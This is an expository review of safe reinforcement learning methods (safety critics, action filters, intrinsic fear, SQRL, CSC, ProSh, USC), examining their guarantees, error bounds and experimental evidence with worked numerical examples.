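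They then had the agent explore using optimistic estimates wherever its critics disagreed, and it found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs. This supports their explanation, but there were only ten runs per setting. The agent was also optimistic about both reward and cost, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower cost estimates from that of higher reward estimates.

### Can anything else correct a false alarm?

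An agent can sometimes correct an overestimate of danger without trying the action, because training a neural network on data about one action also changes its estimates for similar ones. If the robot safely crosses a narrow ledge, the critic may lower its estimate of danger for a wider ledge that the filter has always blocked.

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only if it predicted 1. For an action filter, predicting 1 means allowing the action. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every label, remains learnable with this one-sided feedback. So blocking actions doesn't make learning impossible in principle. But the theory allows the learner some mistakes, and for a robot, one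 mistake of the wrong kind could be a serious accident.

Generalisation can also make an agent treat safe states as dangerous. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* that an agent that minimises contact with one remembered danger will stop exploring the states near it. A self-driving car, for example, might avoid all other vehicles when it should drive safely among them.

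Shared data can help if they come from someone who still takes the blocked action, such as a human operator who drives the robot across the bridge. Data from a fleet of robots with the same filter help much less, because every robot avoids the same actions. Denrell notes a similar problem with online reviews. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, so bad reviews last longer than good ones.

The agent can also try some blocked actions at random. The apple-tasting algorithm in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) similarly checks some randomly chosen cases that its classifier would have skipped, because the classifier learns of its errors only when it predicts a disagreement. A check takes little effort when it only requires a label, but an agent that tries a blocked action may have an accident. If a filter blocks ten actions, of which one is safe and nine each have a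 0.5 risk of an accident, trying each action once causes 4.5 accidents on average and gives only one observation of the safe action.

Random exploration can also be too slow. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually takes the action with the best average so far and sometimes takes a random one. (Here ε is the rate of random choices, not the filter's threshold.) Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The algorithm never stops exploring, but as ε falls towards zero, the probability that it picks the lever with the certain reward approaches 1. After a lucky run it pulls the risky lever often, so the average soon falls back towards 0, but after an unlucky run it rarely pulls that lever, so the low average lasts.

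If the risky lever is better on average, the bias is temporary. Similarly, an agent may eventually stop avoiding an action whose true risk is well below the threshold, but this could take a long time. For example, an agent with ten actions that chooses at random on 1% of its steps will try a particular blocked action about once in a thousand steps. Haupt and Narayanan remove the bias either by reweighting each payoff by how likely the algorithm was to choose that action, or by adding a bonus for actions with little data.

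### Intrinsic fear and repeated accidents

Forgetting can remove a false alarm, but it also erases correct warnings, and the agent then repeats its accidents. Lipton and colleagues called their remedy intrinsic fear and tested it on the hill game from the previous section and several other tasks.

In this method the second network, the fear model, estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, the fear radius. Its examples of danger are the states within that radius before a catastrophe, and its examples of safety include the earlier states of the same episode. The training target for the Q-network is

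r + max_a' Q(s',a') − λF(s')

where r is the reward, s' is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5 steps.

The fear radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some runs still had many catastrophes. In those runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. More successful runs often had predictions between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent earlier warning. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20 steps.

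Further experiments with intrinsic fear used three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear brought more reward and fewer deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary network never scored within the time limit, but the one with intrinsic fear learned to play. In Seaquest, the network with intrinsic fear earned more reward but died about as often. This can happen because a penalty, unlike a filter, lets the agent accept danger in exchange for enough reward.

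Saunders and colleagues later tested whether forgetting causes repeated accidents. In the game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The blocker stopped each attempt, and the agent received a large penalty for it. Even after long training, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode. Making the policy deterministic, so that it no longer chose actions at random, raised the rate to 0.079. With learning switched off, the rates fell to 0.003 for the random policy and 0 for the deterministic one, so continued learning was the main cause. The blocker stayed in place throughout, and no catastrophe occurred in Pong.

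Lipton and colleagues also analysed how much reward the agent loses because of fear. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, the fear model is exact, and the best policy spends at most a fraction d of its time in danger states. The agent trained with fear then loses at most λd in average reward per step, so it loses nothing if the best policy never enters a danger state. For d = 0.01, the maximum loss is only 0.005 with λ = 0.5, the value for the Atari games, but 0.4 with λ = 40, which is a large part of the possible reward.

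A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. If training uses the full discount factor, the expected loss is at most proportional to

λ (V + log(1/δ)) / N

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is, N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. More data therefore reduce the loss, and a larger penalty makes the same errors more costly.

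The bound is too loose for a designer to work out from it how much data is enough. The proof limits the classifier's average error to 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N. An error rate can't exceed 1, so even with V = 100, which is small for a neural network, the limit is uninformative for any N up to 320,000. The theorem also treats missed dangers and false alarms alike, and it limits lost reward rather than the number of catastrophes. An appendix adds a term to account for the agent visiting different states as its policy changes.

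More recent methods still have the agent remember danger, but they change what it remembers. Gao and colleagues, who cite intrinsic fear, store unsafe states from the previous version of the policy and raise the estimated cost of states that resemble them. Sanchez and colleagues train their fear network on a few example sequences supplied from outside, so the agent doesn't have to die to learn what to avoid. When they changed the threshold for activating the fear response, the agent showed a range of avoidance behaviours that they compare to human anxiety disorders.

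## How accurate must the Q-function be for a safety guarantee to hold?

The safety guarantee for SQRL assumes that the learned Q-function is exact. A filter that uses an inexact Q-function can still limit the true risk if its designer knows how large the errors can be. However, training reduces the average error, while a guarantee depends on the largest error.

### SQRL's theorem and its assumptions

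Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if the filter removes every action with a risk value of ε or more, the agent's discounted probability of failure stays below ε. This applies to every policy that arises during fine-tuning. The proof needs four assumptions, which they did not impose on their experiments:

1. The critic gives the exact risk value of every state and action that the agent experiences.
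2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

The safety guarantee depends mainly on the Q-values being exact. The filtered policy's risk in a state is the average of the risk values of the actions it may choose there, so if none of them exceeds ε, neither does the average. This argument fails if the critic underestimates some of these risks.

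The minimum failure probability ensures that the filter blocks every action that could cause a failure on the next step. This probability must exceed ε/γ, because discounting can reduce the risk value of such an action to γ times its failure probability. Without this assumption, the agent can repeatedly take small risks. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling on every step. At γ = 0.7, SQRL's default, its risk value is only 0.023, well under the default threshold of 0.1. Yet over 500 steps, the length of an episode for SQRL's quadruped, the robot has a 99% chance of falling. The theorem still holds here only because it limits the discounted probability of failure.

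If the pre-training data don't cover the states and actions the agent encounters during fine-tuning, the critic has to extrapolate. This is hard to avoid, since fine-tuning is meant to teach the agent something new, such as running faster. Even full coverage is not enough if the environment changes. In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under the quadruped's feet by 25% for fine-tuning, so the same movement in the same state could carry a different risk from the one the critic had learned in the original environment.

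If no action in a state has an acceptable risk, SQRL takes the least risky one, and the risk from that state onward can exceed ε. The fourth assumption is too weak to prevent this because it requires only some chance of reaching another safe state, which even an action that fails 99% of the time provides. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that some action has a risk value below ε.

### How much error can a filter tolerate?

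Suppose every estimate is within η of the true risk of the filtered policy. The designer can then lower the filter's limit from ε to ε − η. For any action that the filter accepts,

true risk ≤ estimated risk + η ≤ (ε − η) + η = ε

The stricter limit also blocks some acceptable actions. The filter still accepts any action whose true risk is at most ε − 2η, because the estimate for that action is at most ε − η.

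With a risk limit of ε = 0.05 and estimates that are off by at most η = 0.02, the filter accepts actions whose estimated risk is at most 0.03. Every accepted action then has a true risk of at most 0.05, and every action with a true risk of 0.01 or less is accepted. Whether the filter accepts an action with a true risk between 0.01 and 0.05 depends on the error in its estimate. If the filter accepted estimates up to 0.05 instead, it could accept actions with a true risk of 0.07.

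The table shows what happens at ε = 0.05 as the critic gets worse.

| Largest error, η | Highest estimate the filter accepts | True risk up to which acceptance is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | none |
| 0.05 | 0 | none |

Once η is more than half of ε, the filter may block even a perfectly safe action. When η reaches ε, the filter accepts only actions with an estimate of exactly zero, which a network whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1 never produces. With such a network, the fallback chooses every action, and the derivation does not limit the risk of those actions.

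Occasional use of the fallback weakens the guarantee less, because the risk value of an accepted action accounts for everything that happens afterwards, including any fallback actions. So if the filter accepts the first action of an episode, the limit of ε applies to the whole episode, provided that η measures the error for the policy with its fallback included.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, prove a similar result for a critic that predicts the worst future violation instead of a probability. They assume a limit on the critic's error without establishing one, and acknowledge that it is hard to know in general when such a limit holds. Their experiments use no safety margin. Theory about expected cost also uses a margin. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), a learner that must stay within its budget plans with a smaller budget, while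 one that may overrun slightly plans with a larger budget.

### From residuals to errors

A designer can't measure η directly because the true risk is unknown. Training works instead on the Bellman residual, which is the gap between an estimate and the value that the risk backup gives for it, averaged over possible next steps. As an earlier section showed, the error in an estimate is the expected discounted sum of the residuals along the agent's future path. If no residual is larger than r, then

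largest error ≤ r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes this as a classical result. At γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.001 allows an error of 0.1, twice the threshold in the table. To guarantee η = 0.02, the largest residual can be at most 0.0002.

A lower discount factor makes the requirement easier to meet. At γ = 0.7, a residual of 0.006 is small enough for η = 0.02, but failures more than a few steps away then barely affect the risk value. At γ = 1, where the risk value is a true probability, the formula gives no bound on the error. If a task always ends within H steps, the error is at most H times the largest residual, so a residual of 0.001 over 500 steps allows an error of up to 0.5.

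Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that this bound is the smallest that holds in general. At γ = 0.99, when the largest residual is 0.001, the largest error can be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.1. The residual can be small when the error is large because an estimate and its target may both be wrong by the same amount.

For example, suppose a patrol robot has a 0.2% chance of failing on every step. At γ = 0.99, its true risk value is 0.165. If the critic estimates 0.065 at every step, the Bellman target is about 0.066, so the residual is only 0.0012. A filter with a threshold of ε = 0.1 would let the robot continue because the estimate is below the threshold, even though the true value is above it.

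Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem when they trained value functions on standard simulated tasks. Minimising the residual directly gave smaller residuals than an iterative method, but larger errors in the values. This happened even when all the data came from the policy being evaluated, and it got worse when the data came from another policy.

### Average error and worst-case error

The residual bound depends on the largest residual over all states and actions, but training minimises an average over the data. Suppose the residual is 0.5 in one record out of 10,000 and zero in the others. The average is only 0.00005, but at γ = 0.99 the largest residual gives an error bound of 50, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. If that one record involves a rewarding action whose risk is underestimated, the agent will tend to choose that action.

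Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that training Q-networks on average error also lets small changes to an agent's observations mislead it, so they train on an approximation of the worst-case residual. This should help with rare states that are in the data, but no training objective can measure the residual in a state missing from the data.

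The training loss doesn't even show the average residual. On the lava bridge, the last step leads to failure with probability 0.1, so without discounting the training target is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. The exact estimate, 0.1, has a mean squared error of 0.09 against these targets. Its residual is zero, and all of the loss comes from chance. Jiang and Xie explain that separating the residual from chance directly requires two independent samples of the next state for the same state and action, which usually means using a simulator. With recorded data, a second function has to estimate the part of the loss due to chance.

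Average error can still support a weaker guarantee if the data cover what the policy does. Suppose the policy takes no action in any state more than C times as often as the data do, with later steps discounted. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the policy's predicted total is then at most

√C × (root-mean-square residual in the data) / (1 − γ)

If the root-mean-square residual is 0.001, C is 100 and γ is 0.99, the limit on the error is 1, which is again useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. If the policy takes even one action that is missing from the data, C is infinite. The result concerns the prediction averaged over starting states, while a filter needs to be right about each action. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise treats coverage as essential for turning a network's fitting error into a limit on a policy's error.

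More data of the same kind may not be enough. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 proof that a standard way of fitting Q-values can diverge even with infinite data and a set of candidate functions that includes the correct one. The usual way to rule this out is to assume that if the network can represent a function, it can also represent the result of applying the backup to that function. A larger network can violate this assumption more badly than a smaller one, so adding capacity isn't a reliable fix.

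### When the policy or the filter changes

An exact critic gives correct values for only one policy. Suppose a robot walks round a circuit with a gap in it. On each lap, it can take a safe path around the gap or jump across, with a 5% chance of falling. Each lap counts as one step, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. If the robot normally takes the safe path, a single jump has a risk value of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is below ε, so the filter allows it. A new policy trained for speed can then jump on every lap. The filter still allows each jump if it uses the old critic, but the robot has a 64% chance of falling within 20 laps.

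Retraining the critic doesn't solve this. For a policy that jumps on every lap, the risk value of a jump is 0.31, so the filter should block the jump. Once the filter blocks jumps, the robot takes the safe path on later laps, so the risk value of a single jump returns to 0.045 and the filter should allow it. In this case, no critic can be exact for the policy it filters. SQRL's theorem excludes this example by assuming that direct risks are either zero or above ε.

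Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, criticise SQRL's critic for being self-referential, and their own method evaluates one fixed policy instead. The tolerance result is self-referential too, because lowering the limit from ε to ε − η changes the filtered policy, and η must then describe the critic's error under the new limit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* keeps its failure bound valid across updates by restricting how far each one can move the policy.

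Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, avoid the dependence on the current policy by having the critic estimate the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after an action. This quantity depends only on the environment, so it doesn't change as the agent learns. To stop small risks from adding up, the agent also keeps a running budget of expected cost:

1. The policy proposes several actions, each with a probability and a share of the budget.
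2. The shield raises any share that is below the critic's estimate of the action's lowest cost.
3. If the expected total is now over budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the total back down.

If the starting budget is large enough to cover the lowest estimated cost, the theorem guarantees that

expected discounted cost ≤ budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

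where Δ is the critic's largest error. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an overrun of 0.2. But if all we know is that the largest residual is 0.001, Δ could be 0.1 and the overrun could be 20. For comparison, an agent that pays a cost of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list cases in which Δ shrinks to zero, including a table of values with enough exploration and a very large network that fits its targets perfectly and stays close to its initial weights. A typical safety critic may not meet either of these conditions on the network, so the second case provides little information about it.

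The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with three runs each. The agent stayed within its cost budget throughout in two running tasks, and after a few steps in two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. In the two tasks where a robot reaches a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost was within the budget, but the spread between runs extended above it. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how large Δ was, so they can't confirm that the theorem explains the agent's safety.

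### What a guarantee may promise

ProSh's guarantee covers only expected cost. In an example from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues with a budget of 0.5, the best permitted policy chooses a costly action half the time. *LexiSafe* (2026) gives the same type of guarantee for agents that learn from a fixed data set. With enough data, the expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen amount. How much data is enough depends on the size of the model and on coverage.

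Some analyses also let an episode with expected cost below the limit offset one with expected cost above it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent's policies have expected costs of 0 in one episode and 0.2 in the next. The total violation is zero if the episodes can offset each other and 0.1 if they can't. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves results for both measures and calls the one without offsetting "hard constraint violation".

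A limit on failure probability is easier to interpret when a failure is a single event, such as a fall. With a limit of 5%, an operator should expect up to 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. SQRL's theorem gives a limit of this kind, but on a discounted probability that gives later failures less weight, so the actual number could be much higher.

Guarantees based on data usually hold only with high probability, which adds a second source of risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded data to build a shield that, with high probability, allows only actions that are safe enough in the true environment. Suppose "safe enough" means a 95% chance of success and the shield is correct with 99% probability. Then the agent may fail in 5% of episodes even if the shield is correct, and one data set in a hundred may produce a shield that allows worse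 actions.

While an agent is still learning, the strength of the guarantee also depends on whether the stated probability applies to each update separately or to the whole of training. A bound that holds with 99% probability at each of 1,000 updates could fail at about ten of them.

What a guarantee of "no violations" means depends on how a violation is defined. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove that their agent has zero violations in every episode. Their constraint is on an expected total, so the agent's policy is always within the limit on average, but the actual total in an unlucky episode can exceed it. The proof covers environments with a known linear structure, and they note that theory for function approximation remains scarce.

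A stricter guarantee is that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Li, Kim and Herbert train for this goal, and it seems to make a practical difference. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, their agent broke the limit on an average of 0.0 steps per episode. Two methods trained to keep such steps to 25 or fewer averaged 28 and 42, with about the same reward.

Rao and Jayanth (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method, once it has converged, gives a policy that is safe at all times. But their tests with neural networks had "near-zero" violations. Safety is even harder to guarantee during training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* points out that an agent that can learn what is dangerous only by failing must fail at least a few times. In some environments, no policy could guarantee safety, even with an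 exact critic. For example, if gusts of wind have no maximum strength, a drone always has some chance of crashing.

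## Does training the critic to overstate danger prevent accidents, and what does it cost?

A safety critic will always make some errors, but its designer can influence their direction. A critic that tends to overestimate risk should miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* introduced a training method based on this idea, called CSC, in 2020. In the paper's experiments, CSC led to fewer failures than the alternatives. Later comparisons are less favourable, and on some tasks an agent with a conservative critic did more damage than one with an ordinary critic.

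### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

CSC adapts a method designed for rewards. To stop extrapolation error from making unfamiliar actions look too rewarding, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty that pushes their estimates down. CSC reverses the sign of the penalty, so that it pushes estimates of risk up. The critic learns by minimising

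α · (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q_C − target)²

The squared term is the ordinary training loss, which pulls each estimate towards its Bellman target. The loss also subtracts the estimated risk of actions the current policy proposes, so training pushes those estimates up. It adds the estimated risk of recorded actions, which pushes those estimates down. The weight α sets the strength of both effects. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a similar penalty for costs and explains that it steers the agent away from actions with uncertain consequences.

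Kumar and colleagues proved that without the term that lowers danger estimates for recorded actions, every estimate errs on the cautious side if α is large enough. They included the term because training a policy usually requires only the average value of its actions, and the term keeps that average cautious while reducing the total distortion. But a filter checks actions one at a time, so a cautious average is not enough.

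For example, suppose the agent is one step from the end of an episode and has two actions. The critic stores a separate estimate for each, and the target equals the true risk. The loss is then smallest when

estimate = true risk + α · (probability under the policy / share of the data − 1)

With α = 0.1, this gives:

| Action | True risk | Share of the data | Probability under the policy | Estimated risk |
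|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 50% | 90% | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 50% | 10% | 0.02 |

The critic estimates the policy's average risk at 0.092 when the true value is 0.028, so it is cautious on average. But it underestimates the risk of B and ranks the two actions in the wrong order, so a filter with ε = 0.05 would block the safer action and allow the more dangerous one. Kumar and colleagues point out that, with rewards, actions that are common in the data can similarly look better than they are. With their simpler penalty, the estimates would be 0.20 and 0.12, and the filter would block both actions.

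A neural network doesn't adjust each estimate separately, so the real effect will be less regular than in the example. The example still shows that a "conservative" critic overstates danger on average but may not do so for the action the agent is about to take.

The penalty can also make false alarms worse. The data contains only actions that pass the filter, but the penalty uses the actions the policy proposes before filtering. If the policy proposes an action 10% of the time but blocking has reduced its share of the data to 1%, the formula adds 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 to its estimated risk. Frequent blocking therefore makes an action even harder to unblock, until the policy stops proposing it.

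### A threshold that moves

SQRL has a fixed threshold, but CSC recalculates its threshold from recent failures:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

χ is the failure probability the designer tolerates per episode, and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. The filter becomes stricter after a round with more failures. With CSC's settings of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, a round in which 1% of episodes fail gives ε = 0.0002. If more than 3% fail, ε is negative and no action can pass, since a risk can't be below zero.

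In the basic algorithm, the agent keeps drawing actions from its policy until one passes the risk threshold. If the critic's risk estimates are very high, no action might ever pass, and the agent would keep drawing forever. The implementation therefore stops after 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not any passed. As a result, the threshold doesn't affect which action the agent takes, and neither does adding the same amount to every estimate.

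The limit χ still affects training. When failures exceed χ, the algorithm increases the weight on risk in the policy's objective, and overestimated risks increase it further. So in CSC, overestimating every action's risk equally mainly changes the policy. Overestimation affects the filter only when the critic raises some estimates more than others.

### When does CSC's failure bound say anything?

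CSC comes with a theorem about the policy that results from each update. With high probability, its chance of failure in an episode is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The symbols, apart from χ and γ, are:

- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more episodes.
- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The cost advantage of an action is its risk minus the average risk of the policy's actions in the same state.
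- δ limits how far one update can move the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- ε_C is the largest change, in any state, in the average risk of the next action when the new policy chooses it instead of the old one. The old policy's risk values measure this change.

The overestimate Δ lowers the bound, which is the theoretical argument for a conservative critic. The last term raises the bound because the critic learned about the old policy, but the agent will follow the new one.

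CSC's experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The last term is then about 1,400 · ε_C, and the term with Δ is 100 · Δ. Ignoring sampling error, Δ has to be at least 14 times ε_C to bring the bound down to χ. The paper's appendix guarantees only that ε_C is at most 2. If ε_C were 2, the overestimate Δ would have to be at least 28, which is impossible because the critic's output is capped at 1.

Perhaps ε_C is much smaller in practice. Even then, the proof limits how much Δ can help. It assumes that every action the agent takes has an estimated risk of at most ε. The estimated advantage of these actions is then also at most ε, and their true advantage averages at least −ε_C, so Δ can't exceed ε + ε_C. Substituting this into the bound, and using the formula for ε, gives

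bound ≥ V + 1,300 · ε_C

If an update changes the average risk by 0.001 in even one state, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. It is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.0008. At γ = 0.9 the factor would be 2.7 instead of 1,300, so it is large mainly because the horizon is long.

The assumption that every action passes the filter also fails whenever the agent has to use its fallback. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* acknowledges that this happens early in training, when the critic is least accurate. Another theorem states that if χ shrinks over time, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The proof drops the last two terms of the bound, which is valid only if Δ is large enough to cancel the effect of the policy change, so this theorem has the same weakness.

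CSC may still be safe, because a method can work well even when its bound is far too loose. The experiments are better evidence than the bound of whether it is safe.

### How many failures did CSC prevent?

The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze, and failed if they spent 25 steps in traps. In one task a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, and in another it had to keep a block inside a marked area. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand.

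The experiments compared CSC with four other methods: an ordinary learner with no safety mechanism, the same learner with a 10-point penalty for each failure, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep expected cost within a limit at each update, and a filter that used the disagreement among 20 critics. Over four random seeds, CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the filter also eventually reached failure rates near zero, but CSC got there much sooner, which matters if each fall damages a real robot.

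A stricter limit χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, which the paper attributes mainly to the critic's approximation error. The failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting with 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states reduced failures considerably.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from overestimating risk. None of the four competitors was CSC with an ordinary critic, so the comparison also includes the effects of CSC's filter and the way it trains its policy. The results were also nearly the same when the researchers raised α, the weight of the penalty, from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 5. A hundredfold increase should have changed the results if the penalty were responsible for most of the improvement.

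One possible explanation is that the penalty barely changed the critic's estimates. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, for an exact learner, the distortion from conservative Q-learning depends on how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data, and disappears when the two are the same. CSC collects new data with its current policy and keeps each update small, so the two policies may have been close.

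An outside test also found that CSC helps, though less consistently. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, counted safety violations during training on ten control tasks. They added CSC's filter to an agent that learns a model of its environment. This agent had fewer violations than CPO on six tasks, and neither had any on two. CSC had more violations in mountain-car (2,389 against 2,374) and pendulum (2,610 against 1,933). When the ratios are averaged across tasks, CSC had about 60% fewer violations than CPO. Some of this difference may come from the learned model, which CPO lacked.

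Anderson and colleagues' own method, SPICE, learns to predict a single step and then calculates which sequences of actions would stay safe for the next few steps, without using a safety critic. It had 73% fewer violations than CSC on average, and only 6 in mountain-car. CSC was safer on three tasks, perhaps because a critic can predict dangers beyond the few steps that SPICE considers. Anderson and colleagues also mention error in SPICE's simple linear model as a possible cause. They object to learned critics mainly because a critic needs many unsafe episodes before it becomes accurate, and overestimating risk doesn't remove this need.

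*COP-Q* (2026) describes two recent methods, CAL and ORAC, that build on this idea by deliberately using high estimates of cost to avoid underestimating it.

### The price in blocked actions

For a filter with a fixed threshold, adding 0.05 to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.05. Uniform overestimation therefore has no advantage over a stricter threshold. It reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms, and the number of extra false alarms for each additional danger caught depends on how well the critic separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

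*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this trade-off. A planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appeared at a random place. The camera image showed the block, and the filter had to reject pushes that would lead to a collision with it or with a wall. The planner relied on a world model, a network that compresses observations into a list of numbers (a latent) and predicts how those numbers will change. One filter used the same latent as the planner, and another used a separate network trained only to tell safe pushes from unsafe ones.

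For each filter, they adjusted the threshold to allow a chosen share of unsafe actions and counted how many safe ones it refused:

| Unsafe actions missed (target) | Safe actions refused, planner's latent | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

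When a designer can accept many misses, the two filters reject about the same share of safe actions. As the limit on misses tightens, the weaker filter has to reject most safe actions. Lowering the miss rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of safe actions rejected by 30 percentage points for the weaker filter and 13 for the better one.

The weaker filter had lost the information it needed. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. No threshold could have helped, because the two scenes in each pair had almost identical scores. The filter with the separate network handled 86% of the pairs correctly.

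A filter can also meet an average limit on misses while its errors are concentrated in one kind of danger. At the 2% setting, the weaker filter missed 15.3% of the dangers that existed only because of the block, but it met the overall target because it predicted collisions with the walls well.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner at the 2% setting. With no filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision. The filter on the planner's latent cut collisions to 4% and goals reached to 39%. With the separate network, the planner reached 72% of the goals, as many as without a filter, and collided in 7% of episodes. So most of the lost performance came from a poor filter, and a filter with better information recovered it with only slightly more collisions. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the trade-off between goals and collisions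 could differ on another task.

Caution lowers the success rate most when the goal is close to the danger. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, safe exploration greatly reduced mistakes in a cart-and-pole task, but the success rate was 70%, compared with about 98% for an agent that ignored safety. The safety policy kept the cart away from states that ended the episode, and some of the goals were near those states. On a simulated drone task, safe exploration made little difference to average success.

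### Why caution should vary between states

To reduce misses without causing as many false alarms, a designer has to be cautious only in some places. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing their method, which stores unsafe states and raises estimated cost only near them, with a version that raises it by a fixed constant everywhere. They report that the fixed-constant version led to worse policies and, unlike their method, is not guaranteed to converge to the best value.

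Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues make a similar objection to CSC in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025, revised 2026). They compared the cost maps of several critics in CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. An ordinary critic underestimated the danger near the edges of hazards. CSC's critic predicted high costs over most of the area, which blurred the boundary between hazards and safe ground.

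Overstating danger can impair the policy's learning because the policy uses the slope of the critic's risk estimate to find which small changes to an action would make it safer. Adding a constant to every estimate leaves the slopes unchanged, so uniform inflation would be harmless here. Inflation does damage when it is uneven or pushes estimates against a ceiling. For example, if three actions have risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the critic adds 0.5 but can't exceed 1, the estimates are 0.6, 1 and 1. The policy can no longer learn that the second action is safer than the third.

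Bethell and colleagues' alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is designed to overestimate costs only where the critic lacks data or predicts an unusually high cost. It first gives each recorded action an uncertainty score, u, which measures how much the critic's prediction depends on that example. If the critic were a table, an entry that appears n times in the training batch would score about 1/n. For a neural network, USC computes the score from the gradients of the critic's output, so an example scores low if other examples in the batch affect the network's weights in the same way.

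The weight on the conservative penalty is then

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

In the table example, a dangerous action that appears once gets a weight of 1.39, and a less dangerous one that appears ten times gets 0.10, so the penalty is about 15 times stronger for the first. USC also draws its comparison actions at random from all possible actions, because a policy that has learned to avoid danger would rarely propose dangerous ones.

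The paper's text describes a penalty that raises the estimated cost of untried actions, but minimising the loss as printed would lower those estimates and raise the estimates for recorded actions. That would encourage caution if the critic estimated rewards, but it estimates costs. The formula may only be misprinted, but if the experiments used it, extra caution about untried actions can't explain USC's results.

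The weighting alone would leave the critic permanently cautious wherever it has little data, so USC adds a refinement step:

1. It selects the most uncertain examples in the batch.
2. For each one, it finds the nearest examples about which the critic is confident.
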